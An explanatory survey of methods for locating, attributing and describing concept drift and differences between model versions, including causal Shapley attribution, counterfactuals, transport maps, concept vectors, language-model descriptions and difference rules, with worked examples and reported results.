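No real dataset follows such a mixture of old and new mechanisms, so the method reweights the old data to imitate one. The weight for a mechanism is the new probability of a value given its parents, divided by the old probability. The method gets this ratio from two window classifiers, one using the variable and its parents and the other using only the parents. In the earlier mail example, suppose a message's length affects its number of links. Two thirds of short messages had few links before the change and one sixth had few links after it, so old short messages get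 a weight of 0.25 if they have few links and 2.5 if they have many. The method cannot handle values that never occurred in the old window, because it has no old data with those values to reweight.

In the example with X and Y, the answer changes when the outcome is a model's error. Suppose a model predicts 2X, which was correct on average in the before window, and X has a standard deviation of 1. If X changes while the old mechanism of Y remains, the model stays correct and its squared error does not rise. Replacing the mechanism then adds 5 to the error. If the mechanism changes first, it adds 2, and the change in X then adds 3. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 1.5 for X and 3.5 for the mechanism. The change in X is harmless on its own, but it adds to the error once the mechanism has changed because it moves the data to larger values, where the outdated prediction is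 further off.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this dependence on the model by changing how strongly colour was related to the label in images of coloured digits. The method attributed all of the accuracy loss to this change for a model with ordinary training, which relied on colour, but attributed almost no loss to it for a model trained to be robust to colour.

Another test used artificial portraits and altered one to six of the nine mechanisms that generated them, such as how smiling depends on age. It checked whether the mechanisms with the largest contributions were the altered ones. The average accuracy was 100% for one altered mechanism, 72% for two and 85% to 93% for three to six. Choosing six of the nine mechanisms at random would be 67% correct on average, so the high figures for many alterations are weaker evidence for the method than they seem. Part of the remaining error arose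 because some alterations hardly affected the model, which is not a fault of the method.

In the main case study, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care. They used records from hospitals in the US Midwest, after removing a third of them, mostly those of older patients, and then applied the model to hospitals in the South. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older patients to the training data then removed 36.6% of the loss in performance. This worked better than retraining on the 250 available Southern records, with or without the Midwestern ones. The attribution to age is credible because the researchers deliberately removed older patients' records, but the correct percentage is unknown.

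Estimating precise percentages takes a lot of data. In a simulation with two variables, the true contribution of one mechanism was 0.17. With 1,000 data points and boosted trees as window classifiers, the estimate was typically off by about 0.18. With 50,000 points, the typical error fell to about 0.04.

### The effect of a wrong causal graph

The direction of an arrow in a causal graph can determine which mechanism drift is attributed to. Suppose 10% of patients have influenza, and 80% of them cough, as do 20% of the other patients. A patient who coughs then has a 31% chance of having influenza. If the share of patients with influenza rises to 30%, that chance rises to 63%. This counts as real drift because the relation between the input (the cough) and the label (influenza) has changed, even though influenza causes coughs as often as before. If the graph's arrow runs from influenza to cough,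 the drift is attributed entirely to the spread of the disease. If the arrow is reversed, the mechanisms for cough and influenza both appear to have changed.

Zhang and colleagues tested such an error in a simulation where X affected Y and only the mechanism of Y changed. With the correct graph, the method attributed nothing to X. With the arrow reversed, it attributed part of the change to each mechanism. The contributions still added up to the total, so checking the sum would not have revealed the mistake.

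They also tried two ways to avoid choosing a graph. The first treats the overall distribution of each variable as a separate mechanism. On the coloured digits, it never attributed the change to colour, because each colour was as common as before even though its relation to the label had changed. The second conditions each variable on all the others. In a simulation with five variables, it usually gave the largest share to the right variable, but the results were noisy when several mechanisms had changed.

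### Changes in how a model uses its inputs

Calculating an error requires labels, which may arrive late or never. *Explanation Shift* (2023), by Mougan and colleagues, uses Shapley values that need no new labels. Each feature's Shapley value is its contribution to the difference between a single prediction and the model's average prediction. The method calculates these values for old and new inputs with the same fixed model, then trains a classifier on them to distinguish old inputs from new ones. A ROC-AUC different from 0.5 indicates that the features contribute differently to predictions on the new inputs.

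Because the contributions add up to the prediction, two inputs with different predictions must have different contributions, but the reverse is not true. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that adds two features. At first, one feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2, and then they swap ranges. The distribution of predictions stays the same, so an operator who monitored only the predictions would miss the change in both features' contributions.

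Contributions can also change when only a correlation does. An earlier paper, *Explanation Shift* (2022), gives an example in which two independent features become correlated while each keeps its own distribution. If the model adds the two features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation rises from 0 to 0.8, the variance of each contribution rises from 1 to 1.22. This assumes that the calculation accounts for the dependence between the features. Simpler versions ignore it and always give a contribution of zero to a feature that the model does not use, so they do not detect a change in that feature.

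Like a window classifier that receives only the features, the method cannot detect purely real drift. If the average of Y rises from 2X to 3X while X keeps its distribution, the contributions stay the same, although a model that predicts 2X now has a larger error. The method can also raise an alarm when the model is as accurate as before, as in the example with swapped ranges, where the label is still the sum of the two features plus noise. An alarm therefore indicates that the model's inputs have changed, but the operator needs labels to find out whether its predictions have become worse.

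### What if nobody knows the graph?

Explanation shift and SGShift need no causal graph, but they do not separate causes from consequences. Methods that do separate them depend on a graph that analysts rarely know. Observational data usually fit several graphs equally well, and ten variables allow up to 2⁹⁰ ways to place the arrows. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that if the data and background knowledge do not determine the graph, they do not determine the Shapley values either.

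Simulations by Zhou and colleagues show that the Shapley method can identify the wrong causes when its graph is wrong. When they reversed the arrows between price, page views and the share of visitors who buy, the method wrongly identified more variables as causes than the simple business decomposition did. No test could have detected the mistake, because the graph linked every pair of variables and so allowed any dependence in the data. When they instead left out the arrows between these variables, the Shapley method again found the wrong causes, and a standard test for faulty graphs did not reject the graph.

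Their own method needs fewer arrows, so the analyst has fewer to justify. It starts from business arithmetic, such as revenue equals price times sales, and adds arrows only where background knowledge strongly supports them. For one year-on-year comparison they added two, from price to sales and from page views to the share of visitors who buy. A mistake in one of these arrows still distorts the result.

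*Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (Komnick, Lammers and colleagues, 2025) also reduces what the analyst has to know. It adds the time of arrival to the graph as a variable. Nothing in the data can influence time, so arrows only lead away from it. An arrow from time to a feature means the feature's mechanism changed. Komnick and colleagues prove that these features are the smallest set whose mechanisms must change to restore the distribution of any chosen window.

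They illustrate this with a sprinkler that switches off late in the day and also when it rains. If the street is dry in the evening, the remedy is to turn the sprinkler back on, as long as it still switches off in the rain. The drift-inducing features described earlier would include the weather, because knowing the weather helps determine whether the time of day explains why the sprinkler is off, but the causal explanation includes only the sprinkler.

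To test the method, Komnick and colleagues planted sudden changes in artificial data modelled on two real datasets. They inferred the arrows with the PC algorithm, which tests which variables remain dependent when others are held fixed. Without the time variable, the algorithm recovered only 19 of 38 arrows for census data and 8 of 26 for data on school pupils. It was much better at finding the arrows from time. When women became more likely to work in technical jobs, it linked time to occupation in nine of ten runs. When girls or boys received extra support at school, it generally found the changed feature, and for girls it did in all ten runs. In an inflation scenario that changed three features at once, it found all three in eight runs and two of the three in the rest.

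A graph that is wrong in many places can therefore still show where drift entered, at least when the change is strong and affects few features. The method also assumes that the data include all the relevant variables. If an unrecorded economic downturn lowers customers' spending, time will appear to affect spending directly, and the method will identify spending, the earliest recorded effect, instead of the downturn that caused it.

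Engineers may not have to infer the graph inside a company's own software. Leest and colleagues propose reading it from the data flow, since a value computed from other values necessarily depends on them. In their example, software turns raw activity logs into daily counts, the counts into features and the features into predictions. If the predictions change, an engineer would first look for the subsystem whose mechanism changed and then for the faulty step within it, such as an error in reading the logs. The proposal has not yet been tested in experiments, and it requires records that follow each observation through every step, which current tools rarely provide. The known part of the graph also excludes the company's customers, so if the raw logs show less activity, the engineer needs assumptions about what drives customers' behaviour to tell a real decline from faulty data collection.

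## How can a located change be described so that a person understands it?

If a decision tree locates the drift in short messages with few links, a person can understand that description directly. A neural network that dates photographs gives only a probability for each picture, based on pixels that mean little individually. The operator then knows which pictures the drift affected, but not what is different about them.

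### Explaining the model that locates the drift

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, explain drift using the many methods that already exist for explaining classifiers. They first train a model to estimate when a data point arrived, as in drift localization, and then apply one of these methods to that model.

This can work because drift is a dependence between data and time, so a perfect model of time given the data would fully capture the drift.

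A model that can detect drift may be a poor basis for explaining it. The model needs only one changed feature to detect drift, but an explanation should ideally cover every feature that changed. Suppose a zoo replaces its red foxes with grey ones and paints their fence on the same day. A classifier could use the fence alone to tell whether each webcam picture was taken before or after the change, and an explanation of that classifier would not mention the foxes.

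The paper's experiments show how much harder it is to find every changed feature. Hinder and colleagues altered between one and five features in streams of 1,000 points and ranked the features by permutation importance, the drop in a model's performance when one feature's values are shuffled. When they set the altered features to zero, a small neural network had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.95 with one altered feature and 0.77 with five. A subtler alteration, shuffling a feature's values, changed only its relation to the other features. With one feature altered this way, the network scored 0.59 and a random forest 0.84.

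A ranking of features is useful when each feature has a meaning. In a simulated water network, where each feature was the reading of one pressure sensor, the ranking identified both faulty sensors after some delay. For images, an explanation method can highlight pixels instead. Hinder and colleagues tried this on a stream of images with vertical strokes before the drift, horizontal strokes after it, and crosses both before and after. They used LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's predictions for inputs close to the one being explained. LIME associated pixels along the vertical midline with the period before the drift and pixels to the left and right with the period after it.

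Highlighting shows where the data changed, but not how. If the method highlights a fox, the foxes may have changed colour or disappeared from the data stream.

### Old examples and their new counterparts

A counterfactual shows the change itself. For a data point x, it is the point x′ that minimises

loss(h(x′), t′) + C · d(x′, x),

where h is the window classifier, t′ is the other window and d measures the difference between the two points. The first term is small if the classifier assigns x′ to the other window. The second keeps x′ close to the original, and the constant C sets how much closeness counts.

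Hinder and colleagues tested this on an imitation of the zoo, a stream of photographs in which dogs, cats, hamsters and three kinds of wolf appeared throughout. Red foxes appeared only before the drift and grey foxes only after it. The method worked as follows:

1. A pretrained network converted each photograph into a list of numbers.
2. Decision trees learned to date the photographs from these numbers, which separated the affected photographs from the rest.
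3. A clustering algorithm grouped the affected photographs and provided a typical example of each group.
4. An optimisation looked for a small change to the example's numbers that would make the trees assign it to the other window.
5. BigGAN, an image generator, turned the altered numbers back into a picture.

The result showed a red fox next to a grey fox in almost the same posture, so a viewer could see at once that the fur colour had changed. But this test used a version of BigGAN built to respect the class of an image, and the drift replaced one class with another. Hinder and colleagues doubt that the method would work as well for changes the generator is not designed to handle.

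The choice of examples matters too, since nobody wants to look at hundreds of pairs. Hinder and Hammer (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift*, define a characteristic example as a point where the probability of the data times their informativity reaches a local maximum, so the example must be both typical and informative. In the mail data, short messages with few links make up 12.5% of all messages and score 0.125 · 0.28 = 0.035, while short messages with many links score 0.175 · 0.14 = 0.024. A message that arrived only once would score just 1/2,000, or 0.0005, even with an informativity of 1 bit.

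To find such examples, the algorithm draws points at random with probabilities proportional to their informativity, so it almost never draws unaffected ones. It clusters the drawn points and takes the real point nearest to the centre of each cluster. It then pairs each example with a similar real point from the other window, choosing all the pairs together to minimize the total distance. Using real points avoids a known weakness of generated counterfactuals, which can change the classifier's output through tiny alterations that mean nothing to a person.

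Hinder and Hammer applied this to electricity market data from south-east Australia, where a new national market opened on 2 May 1997. The pairs differed only in the demand in Victoria and the power transferred between states. The algorithm matched typical old records with nearly identical new ones, but it found no close match among the old records for typical new ones. The range of the data had therefore widened rather than moved. This description is correct, but the change partly reflects how the dataset was made, because its creators had filled in constant values for these features for the period before the market opened.

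In another test, the handwritten digits 1 and 3 appeared only before the drift, 7 and 8 only after it, and 4 in both windows. The algorithm never included a 4 in its pairs, and it tended to match 1s with 7s and 3s with 8s. These matches reflect only which shapes look alike, but a viewer could wrongly conclude from them that the 1s had turned into 7s. A counterfactual shows what a similar data point looks like in the other window, but we can't tell from the data what would have become of the original point.

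In *Contrasting Explanation of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Artelt and colleagues (2022) tested whether counterfactuals identify the feature that changed. They drew two windows of 500 weather records each and simulated a fault in one sensor. A feature counted as changed if unusually many counterfactuals altered it. When the fault set the readings to zero, the method identified the sensor perfectly. When the fault added random noise, precision was 0.84 and recall 0.91. These figures assume perfect knowledge of which records had drifted. When the team mislabeled 40% of the records as unaffected, precision for the noisy sensor fell to 0.78 and recall to 0.85. The method therefore tolerated many localization errors, at least when only one feature had changed.

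### Moving the old data onto the new

A transport map describes a change as a general rule, so the viewer doesn't have to work out what pairs of examples have in common. The map is a function T that moves every old data point so that the moved points resemble the new data. For example, a simple transport map could add 50 words to every message.

Many different maps can turn one dataset into another. Optimal transport, described earlier, selects one of them, but it may move each point differently, which makes the map unreadable. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, therefore search only among maps that a person could read. They minimise

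E[c(x, T(x))] + λ · φ(T(X₀), X₁),

where the first term is the average cost of moving an old point x, and φ measures how much the moved old data T(X₀) still differ from the new data X₁. A larger λ puts more weight on the fit.

"Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts" proposes two kinds of readable map from the old data to the new. A k-sparse map changes at most k features. The algorithm selects the k features whose averages changed most, then either adds the change in each average to every point or moves each point along these features as optimal transport would. A k-cluster map divides the data into k groups and moves all the points in a group by the same amount. To form the groups, the algorithm pairs old and new points by optimal transport, joins each pair into one record and clusters these records. Clustering the two windows separately could produce groups that don't correspond, such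 as one large and one small group before the change and two equal groups after it.

The operator chooses k with the help of a measure called PercentExplained:

PercentExplained = 1 − D(T(X₀), X₁) / D(X₀, X₁).

Here D is the average squared distance between the points that optimal transport pairs across the two datasets. The result is 100% if the moved data match the new data exactly and 0% if the map moves nothing.

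For example, suppose the length of messages, in hundreds of words, rises by 3, the number of links rises by 1, and nothing else changes. The original distance is 3² + 1² = 10. A map that changes only the length leaves a distance of 1, so it explains 90% of the drift. If the system records length in thousands of words, the rise is 0.3 and the same map explains only 8%. Kulinski and Inouye warn that unsuitable scales can make an explanation misleading. Choosing features by their averages can also miss drift. If the correlation between two features changes sign while their averages stay the same, a k-sparse map that shifts features by the change in their averages explains none of the drift.

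Kulinski and Inouye tried k-cluster maps on US census data, with men as the "before" data and women as the "after" data. On average, women were 20 percentage points less likely to earn more than $50,000. With four clusters, the largest difference appeared among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where the share of high earners fell from nearly 100% for men to 38% for women. The map points to a group that can't be seen in the averages, but income was one of the features that defined the clusters, so the men in this cluster are mostly high earners and do not represent all middle-aged male graduates.

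One experiment compared online comments about women with comments about men, using a vocabulary of about 30,000 words. A 10-sparse map, which changed only ten words and shifted each by the difference in its average between the two groups, explained 2.8% of the difference. When the map could change each comment separately, three changes (adding "man" and "men" and removing "woman") explained 10.8%, and ten changes still explained only 16.8%. This better fit is harder to interpret because the list of words no longer specifies which comments gain or lose them.

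For images, Kulinski and Inouye showed the transformed pictures themselves instead of using readable maps. They trained an image generator to translate tissue slides between five hospitals. Viewers could then see the same slide in each hospital's style, which made it clear that the hospitals stained their samples differently. This was less clear from unpaired slides. In tests on portraits, such generators sometimes failed to change the content of an image, for example to turn a person wearing a hat into a bald person.

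### Replacing pixels with concepts

An operator with thousands of images may want to know how often each visible element appears before and after the change. *Conceptualizing Concept Drift* (Roberts, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counts these elements with concept activation vectors. Each vector is a direction in a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as grey fur.

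The method begins by converting each image into activations with a pretrained network and training a window classifier on them. To find concepts, it cuts the images into patches and arranges the patches' activations in a matrix A, with one row per patch. It then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

A ≈ U · Vᵀ.

The columns of V are the concepts, and each row of U contains the amount of each concept in one patch. Because no entry in U or V is negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out, so they tend to correspond to parts of the image. The method extracts ten concepts from each window separately.

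Next, it hides the concepts in many combinations and measures how much each one contributes to the variation in the classifier's output. This identifies the most important concept for dating each image. The final explanation is a chart showing, for each concept, the share of before images and the share of after images in which it was the most important.

One case study used a stream of 500 photographs of wolves and foxes. Red wolves and Arctic foxes appeared only before the drift, white wolves and grey foxes only after it, and other animals in both windows. The chart's leading concepts from the before window showed a red wolf's body and an Arctic fox's head and fur, while those from the after window showed white wolves and a grey fox. Two concepts from both windows showed a timber wolf's face and a red fox, neither of which had drifted.

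To test how much information the chart loses, Roberts and colleagues dated each image using only its most important concept. Over 50 runs with different animals drifting, this rule was 77.2% accurate, compared with 79.0% for the full classifier, and the two agreed on 85% of images. On photographs of food, the rule was 78.8% accurate and the full classifier 81.5%. Each class of image was randomly assigned to appear before the drift, after it or both. If these roles were equally likely, about a third of the images could only be dated by guessing, so the highest possible average accuracy would be about 83% rather than 100%.

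A person still has to interpret the chart, because the method supplies numbered concepts and sample patches rather than names. Learning the concepts separately for each window can also split one unchanged element into two entries, and an analyst who sees only one of them might think something has disappeared.

### Describing the difference in words

A language model can describe how two collections of text differ. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method with two parts, a proposer and a verifier. The proposer, a version of the language model GPT-3, reads five texts from each collection and completes a sentence about how they differ. The method first trains a window classifier and often selects texts that the classifier confidently assigns to one window, so that the proposer sees clear examples. Repeating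 this with different texts produces 60 candidate descriptions.

Five texts may be unrepresentative, so the verifier checks every candidate on 400 random pairs of one old and one new text. For the description "mentions a delivery", it answers whether the new text fits the description better than the old one, then answers the same question with the texts swapped. The score is

½ · (share of "yes" − share of "yes" when swapped + 1).

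In the first mail example, delivery notices rose from 5% to 15% of messages. When each new message is paired with an old one, only the new message is a delivery notice in 14.25% of pairs, and only the old one is in 4.25%, so a perfect verifier would give a score of 55%. A description of this kind is in effect a window classifier written in words, and 55% is also the best accuracy of a window classifier whose only input is whether a message is a delivery notice.

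Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 54 pairs of text collections whose differences people had already described. They counted a success if one of the five best descriptions was close to a human one, and they rated the descriptions without knowing which system had written them. A medium-sized GPT-3 without task-specific training or a verifier succeeded in 7% of cases. Adding both raised this to 61%, and a larger model reached 76%.

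Some descriptions revealed differences that users of the data had overlooked. Researchers had used one collection to test whether a model can distinguish subjective from objective sentences, but the method correctly described the collection as film reviews versus plot summaries. For a collection of text messages, the method showed that models trained on the data always treated messages with links as spam.

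An analyst can also choose the descriptions in advance. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) compares human-written and machine-written texts on a fixed list of attributes, including formal language, neutral tone and technical references. A fixed list makes the results easier to compare, but it can't reveal differences in attributes that aren't on it.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) test descriptions more strictly with a more recent method in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They compare two language models' answers to the same prompts, grouping related prompts and splitting each group in two. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the first part and describes how they differ. Another receives this description and single answers from the second part, without labels showing which model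 wrote them, and scores how well each answer fits the description. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two compared models, and a correction limits the false discovery rate to 5%.

Pope and colleagues checked whether the method finds a known difference by instructing one copy of a model to adopt a persona and leaving the other copy unchanged. They did this for 36 personas, with four runs each, and searched for the difference using 35 groups of prompts about other personas. On average, 34.6 of the 35 groups produced a description that passed the test. At least one description matched the persona in every run, and on average 65% of the groups produced a match.

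The other descriptions did not match the persona, and most described related but less specific traits. They still separated the two models on new answers to related prompts, with a ROC-AUC of 0.90 compared with 0.96 for the matching descriptions. The test therefore cannot establish that a description names the change someone actually made, even when the description is true, statistically sound and useful for telling two collections apart.

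Using the same prompts for both models also avoids a problem with most data streams, which is that the before and after windows contain different inputs. In ordinary mail, for example, a description such as "is more polite" may only reflect a change of topic.

### Do the explanations help people?

In most of these tests, researchers plant a change and check whether the explanation contains it. PercentExplained and the accuracy of the one-concept rule instead measure how much of the drift a simplified description preserves. Neither kind of test shows whether a reader will draw the right conclusion. Kulinski and Inouye assume that a map with fewer features or clusters is at least as easy to understand, and they leave testing with people to others because such tests are expensive and depend on context. They also caution that readers may mistake these explanations for causal ones.

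In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) asked 60 participants to find out how a new collection of portraits differed from an old one. ("Covariate shift" is another name for virtual drift.) In one task, only the new portraits included glasses, smiles and neckties; in the other, hats and facial hair were new. Participants had 10 to 20 minutes per task and could give up to five answers.

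All participants saw old and new images side by side, sorted by how unusual a detection model scored them. Depending on the condition, participants either chose one suspicious image and saw similar ones from both collections, or browsed ready-made clusters. The conditions also differed in whether the software measured similarity with the activations of an ordinary pretrained network or with those of a model trained to distinguish the new images from the old. The table shows how many of the 15 participants in each condition found each change.

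| What participants saw | Glasses | Smiles | Neckties | Hats | Facial hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar images, pretrained network | 4 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Clusters, pretrained network | 4 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Similar images, drift model | 7 | 13 | 4 | 15 | 6 |
| Clusters, drift model | 11 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 2 |

Participants who started from a single image and used the drift model did best overall. In the first task, 85% of their answers were correct on average, compared with 35% to 48% in the other conditions. But they found only 53% of the changes, and only two of the 15 found all three. Nearly everyone noticed the hats but few noticed the neckties, so the kind of change mattered at least as much as the display.

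The evidence for any single advantage is weaker than it seems. Olson and colleagues report 30 comparisons between conditions. Six have p-values below 0.05, but none of the reported values is below the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of about 0.0017. Every participant used some version of the new display, so the study doesn't measure how much the display helps compared with just looking through the images. The study also had no task in which nothing had changed, so it doesn't measure how often people see drift that isn't there.

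Studies of this kind appear to be rare. The papers that introduced counterfactuals, transport maps and concept vectors for drift report no comparable experiment, so it is unclear whether any of them helps an operator more than well-chosen raw examples. A later study, *Beyond One Output* (2026), asked people how they compare collections of text from language models. Participants had no common measure of difference and relied on their impressions from reading anywhere from a handful of outputs to hundreds. One participant wondered whether stories with many different plots count as similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

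## Where do an old and a new version of a model decide differently?

When an operator retrains a spam filter after a drift alarm, the filter's decisions also change. The methods described so far show how the messages changed, but users notice which messages the new filter blocks. Data drift does not always require different decisions, and retraining can change a model's decisions on inputs that did not drift.

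### When does drift move the best boundary?

A decision boundary is the border in input space where a classifier's answer switches. Hinder and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss*, work out when drift forces this border to move. They start from a fixed set of candidate models, such as all filters that block messages with more than a certain number of links. A model's loss is its average error, and the lowest loss is the smallest that any candidate can reach in a given window. They define three events:

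- Strong model drift means that no candidate does well in both windows. There is a margin C > 0 such that every candidate exceeds the lowest loss by more than C in at least one of them.
- Weak model drift means that at least one candidate that was optimal before the change is no longer optimal after it.
- Loss drift means that the loss of a previously optimal candidate rises.

The paper's first theorem covers yes-or-no labels, squared error, and candidate models that predict probabilities and can approximate any continuous function. Under these conditions, strong model drift occurs exactly when there is real drift, so virtual drift alone never forces the model to change. The paper counts decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers among these flexible models.

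Linear models, however, may have to change their answers even when the correct rule stays the same. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when two features have the same sign. Before the change, the first feature is always negative, so "yes" means that the second is negative too. Afterwards, the first feature is always positive, so "yes" means that the second is positive. A linear model has to reverse how it uses the second feature, whereas a decision tree can learn both cases. In the experiments, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers gained most from training on data from both sides of a virtual drift, and linear models gained nothing.

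Another theorem connects these events to retraining, assuming that the training algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the lowest loss if it has enough data. Strong model drift then guarantees that a model trained on new data will outperform one trained on old data. If retraining brings such an improvement, there must be at least weak model drift. If the lowest loss is also the same in both windows, retraining helps exactly when the old model's loss rises. Operators who retrain whenever the error rises are relying on the lowest loss staying the same, usually without checking that it does.

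When the lowest achievable loss rises, the error can increase even though the best boundary hasn't moved. Suppose a filter blocks every message with more than five links and is always right. If a third of the labels, chosen at random, then become wrong, the filter's error rises from 0 to 33%, but no other limit on links would do better. This is real drift, but it doesn't contradict the first theorem, which concerns predicted probabilities. The best predicted probability of spam for a message with more than five links falls from 100% to 67%, which is still high enough that the filter should block it.

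A model's error can stay the same after the best decision boundary moves, if the lowest achievable error has fallen. Suppose 200 of 1,000 messages have exactly three links, and 120 of these are spam. All messages with fewer links are legitimate, and all with more are spam. The best filter blocks messages with three or more links and makes 80 mistakes, an error of 8%. The spammers then add more links to their 120 messages. The old filter still blocks the 80 legitimate messages with three links, so its error remains 8%, but a filter that blocked only messages with more than three links would now make no mistakes.

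The paper proves this is possible with a smaller example, in which the old model's loss stays at 1/4 while the lowest possible loss falls to 0. The paper states the old model's loss as 1/2, but the distributions it gives yield 1/4. In this example, one boundary is optimal in both windows, so the model drift is only weak. In the mail example the drift is strong, because a filter that allowed three links would have made 120 mistakes before the change.

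### Asking both versions about the same input

An operator who has both versions can run them on the same inputs and see directly where their decisions differ, instead of inferring the change from the error. The comparison requires no correct labels. WhyShift, by contrast, has to estimate two label rules from separate samples.

Suppose a bank's old model approves 60% of loan applications. The new version also rejects anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their annual income, which changes 6% of all decisions from approval to rejection. If the bank runs both versions on the same 1,000 applications, its estimate of that 6% has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points. If it instead compares the old version's approval rate on 1,000 applications with the new version's rate on another 1,000, the standard error is about 2.2 points. The bank would then need almost nine times as many applications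 per version to bring the standard error down to 0.75 points.

Pairing also reveals changes that cancel out. Nair, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *What Changed?*, note that a retrained model may differ from the old one in some segments even though its overall accuracy is unchanged. With yes-or-no answers, exactly one version is right whenever the two disagree. If 6% of decisions change but accuracy stays the same, the new version has corrected 3% of all cases and introduced errors in another 3%. To find the difference in accuracy, the bank only needs the correct answers for the cases where the versions disagree.

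### Learning rules for the disagreement region

A list of 600 changed decisions doesn't tell the bank what they have in common. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, propose difference modelling, which trains a third model to predict where the other two disagree. Their algorithm, DeltaXplainer, has four steps:

1. Pool the inputs on which the two versions were trained.
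2. Run both versions on every input and label it 1 if their answers differ and 0 if they agree.
3. Train a decision tree to predict this label, with a minimum number of inputs per leaf.
4. Turn each branch that ends in "disagree" into a rule, merging repeated conditions on the same feature into one range.

The method works with any pair of yes-or-no classifiers because it uses only their predictions. The rules cannot overlap, since each input falls into exactly one leaf.

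Accuracy is misleading for judging such rules when few decisions changed. Suppose the bank has 10,000 applications, of which 900 exceed the debt limit. The old version already rejected 300 of these, mostly because of low income, so 600 decisions changed. The table compares three possible rules by their accuracy and by their precision and recall for changed decisions.

| Description of the difference | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
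|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 0 | 0 | 94.0% | undefined | 0% |
| Debt above 40% of income | 900 | 600 | 97.0% | 67% | 100% |
| Debt above 40% and income above $30,000 | 560 | 540 | 99.2% | 96% | 90% |

The claim that nothing changed is 94% accurate but useless, because it identifies none of the changed decisions. The second description matches the bank's new policy exactly, but a third of the applicants it flags got the same decision from both versions. A precise description of where the versions disagree must also specify which applicants the old version would have approved.

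Rida and colleagues tested DeltaXplainer on streams of 10,000 records. They altered the second part of each stream, then trained one random forest on the first part as the old version and another on the whole stream as the new version. The table shows the average results for an electricity market dataset, with at least 1% of the data in each leaf.

| Alteration of the later data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Number of rules |
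|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Shuffled values | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 30.3 |
| Fixed amount added | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 7.5 |

The rules were almost equally accurate for noise and for the fixed shift, but they found only a quarter of the decisions changed by noise and most of those changed by the shift. The averages imply that noise changed roughly 5% of decisions, so always predicting "no difference" would have been about as accurate as the rules. On simulated loan data with noise, a tree without a minimum leaf size was 99% accurate but found 12% of the changes, and 79% of the cases it flagged were false alarms.

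The minimum leaf size controls how detailed the description is. For the fixed shift, raising it from a single record to 1% of the data cut the number of rules from 45 to between 7 and 8, with almost no loss of precision or recall. At 10%, the method found no rules at all for the noisy data. Rida and colleagues use the number and length of the rules as a proxy for readability and leave user tests to later work.

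A loan example shows that readable rules still need interpretation. After a shift in age, salary and education level, DeltaXplainer produced four rules covering 6.4% of applicants. All four required a salary above $170,824.88, and two applied only to people older than 109 or 129. Such ages occurred only because the experiment added a fixed amount to everyone's age. The rules correctly located the disagreement, but it involved inputs unlike any the old version had seen in training, so they give little information about how the two versions treat ordinary applicants.

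### Joint surrogate trees

A difference rule describes the applicants on whom two versions disagree, but not what either version decides about the rest. *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) shows the differences within the versions' overall decision logic. The method approximates each version with a surrogate, a decision tree that stands in for the more complicated model. It trains the two trees together so that they share the splits nearest the root and separate only further down, where the versions behave differently.

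In the loan example, both trees might first split on income and reject applicants below $30,000. Above that amount, the old version's tree would end in "approve", while the new version's tree would split again on debt. A reader can see that the debt limit is new and why it doesn't affect applicants with low incomes. DeltaXplainer's rule would contain the same two conditions but wouldn't show which one was new.

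Training the trees together matters because surrogates trained separately can differ even where the models agree. One tree might split on income and the other on a closely related feature such as rent. Nair and colleagues' earlier method approximates each version with a separate set of rules, then needs user input to compare them.

Surrogates have to imitate two complete models, even if the models differ in only a small part of their behaviour. An error in either imitation can look like a disagreement or hide one. Haldar and colleagues therefore grow the trees further in selected regions, which improves the precision of the predicted differences. They report that the joint trees are concise and reproduce the differences as faithfully as simpler approaches do, so the advantage is mainly readability. Difference modelling is enough for a bank that only wants a list of affected applicants, but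 a bank that has to justify the new policy would learn more from the joint trees.

### Same answer, different reasons

After a small update, the old and new versions of a model may agree on every available input and still follow different rules. In *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021) look for such differences using counterfactuals, the smallest changes to an input that would change a model's answer. For each input that both versions classify correctly, they find one counterfactual per version and compare the two feature by feature.

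Suppose both versions reject an applicant, and the applicant is equally far from the decision boundary in each. The old version uses only income, and the applicant would need to earn $5,000 more to be approved. The new version gives income a weight of 0.8 and debt a weight of −0.6, so the smallest sufficient change is $4,000 more income and $3,000 less debt. The applicant therefore needs different advice even though the decision is the same.

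Artelt and colleagues prove that, for linear models like these, the two alterations can be used to measure how far the boundary turned. The cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the example, the alterations (5, 0) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 20/25 = 0.8, the same as the weights (1, 0) and (0.8, −0.6). More complicated models are often nearly linear close to a given point, so the comparison can still be informative there.

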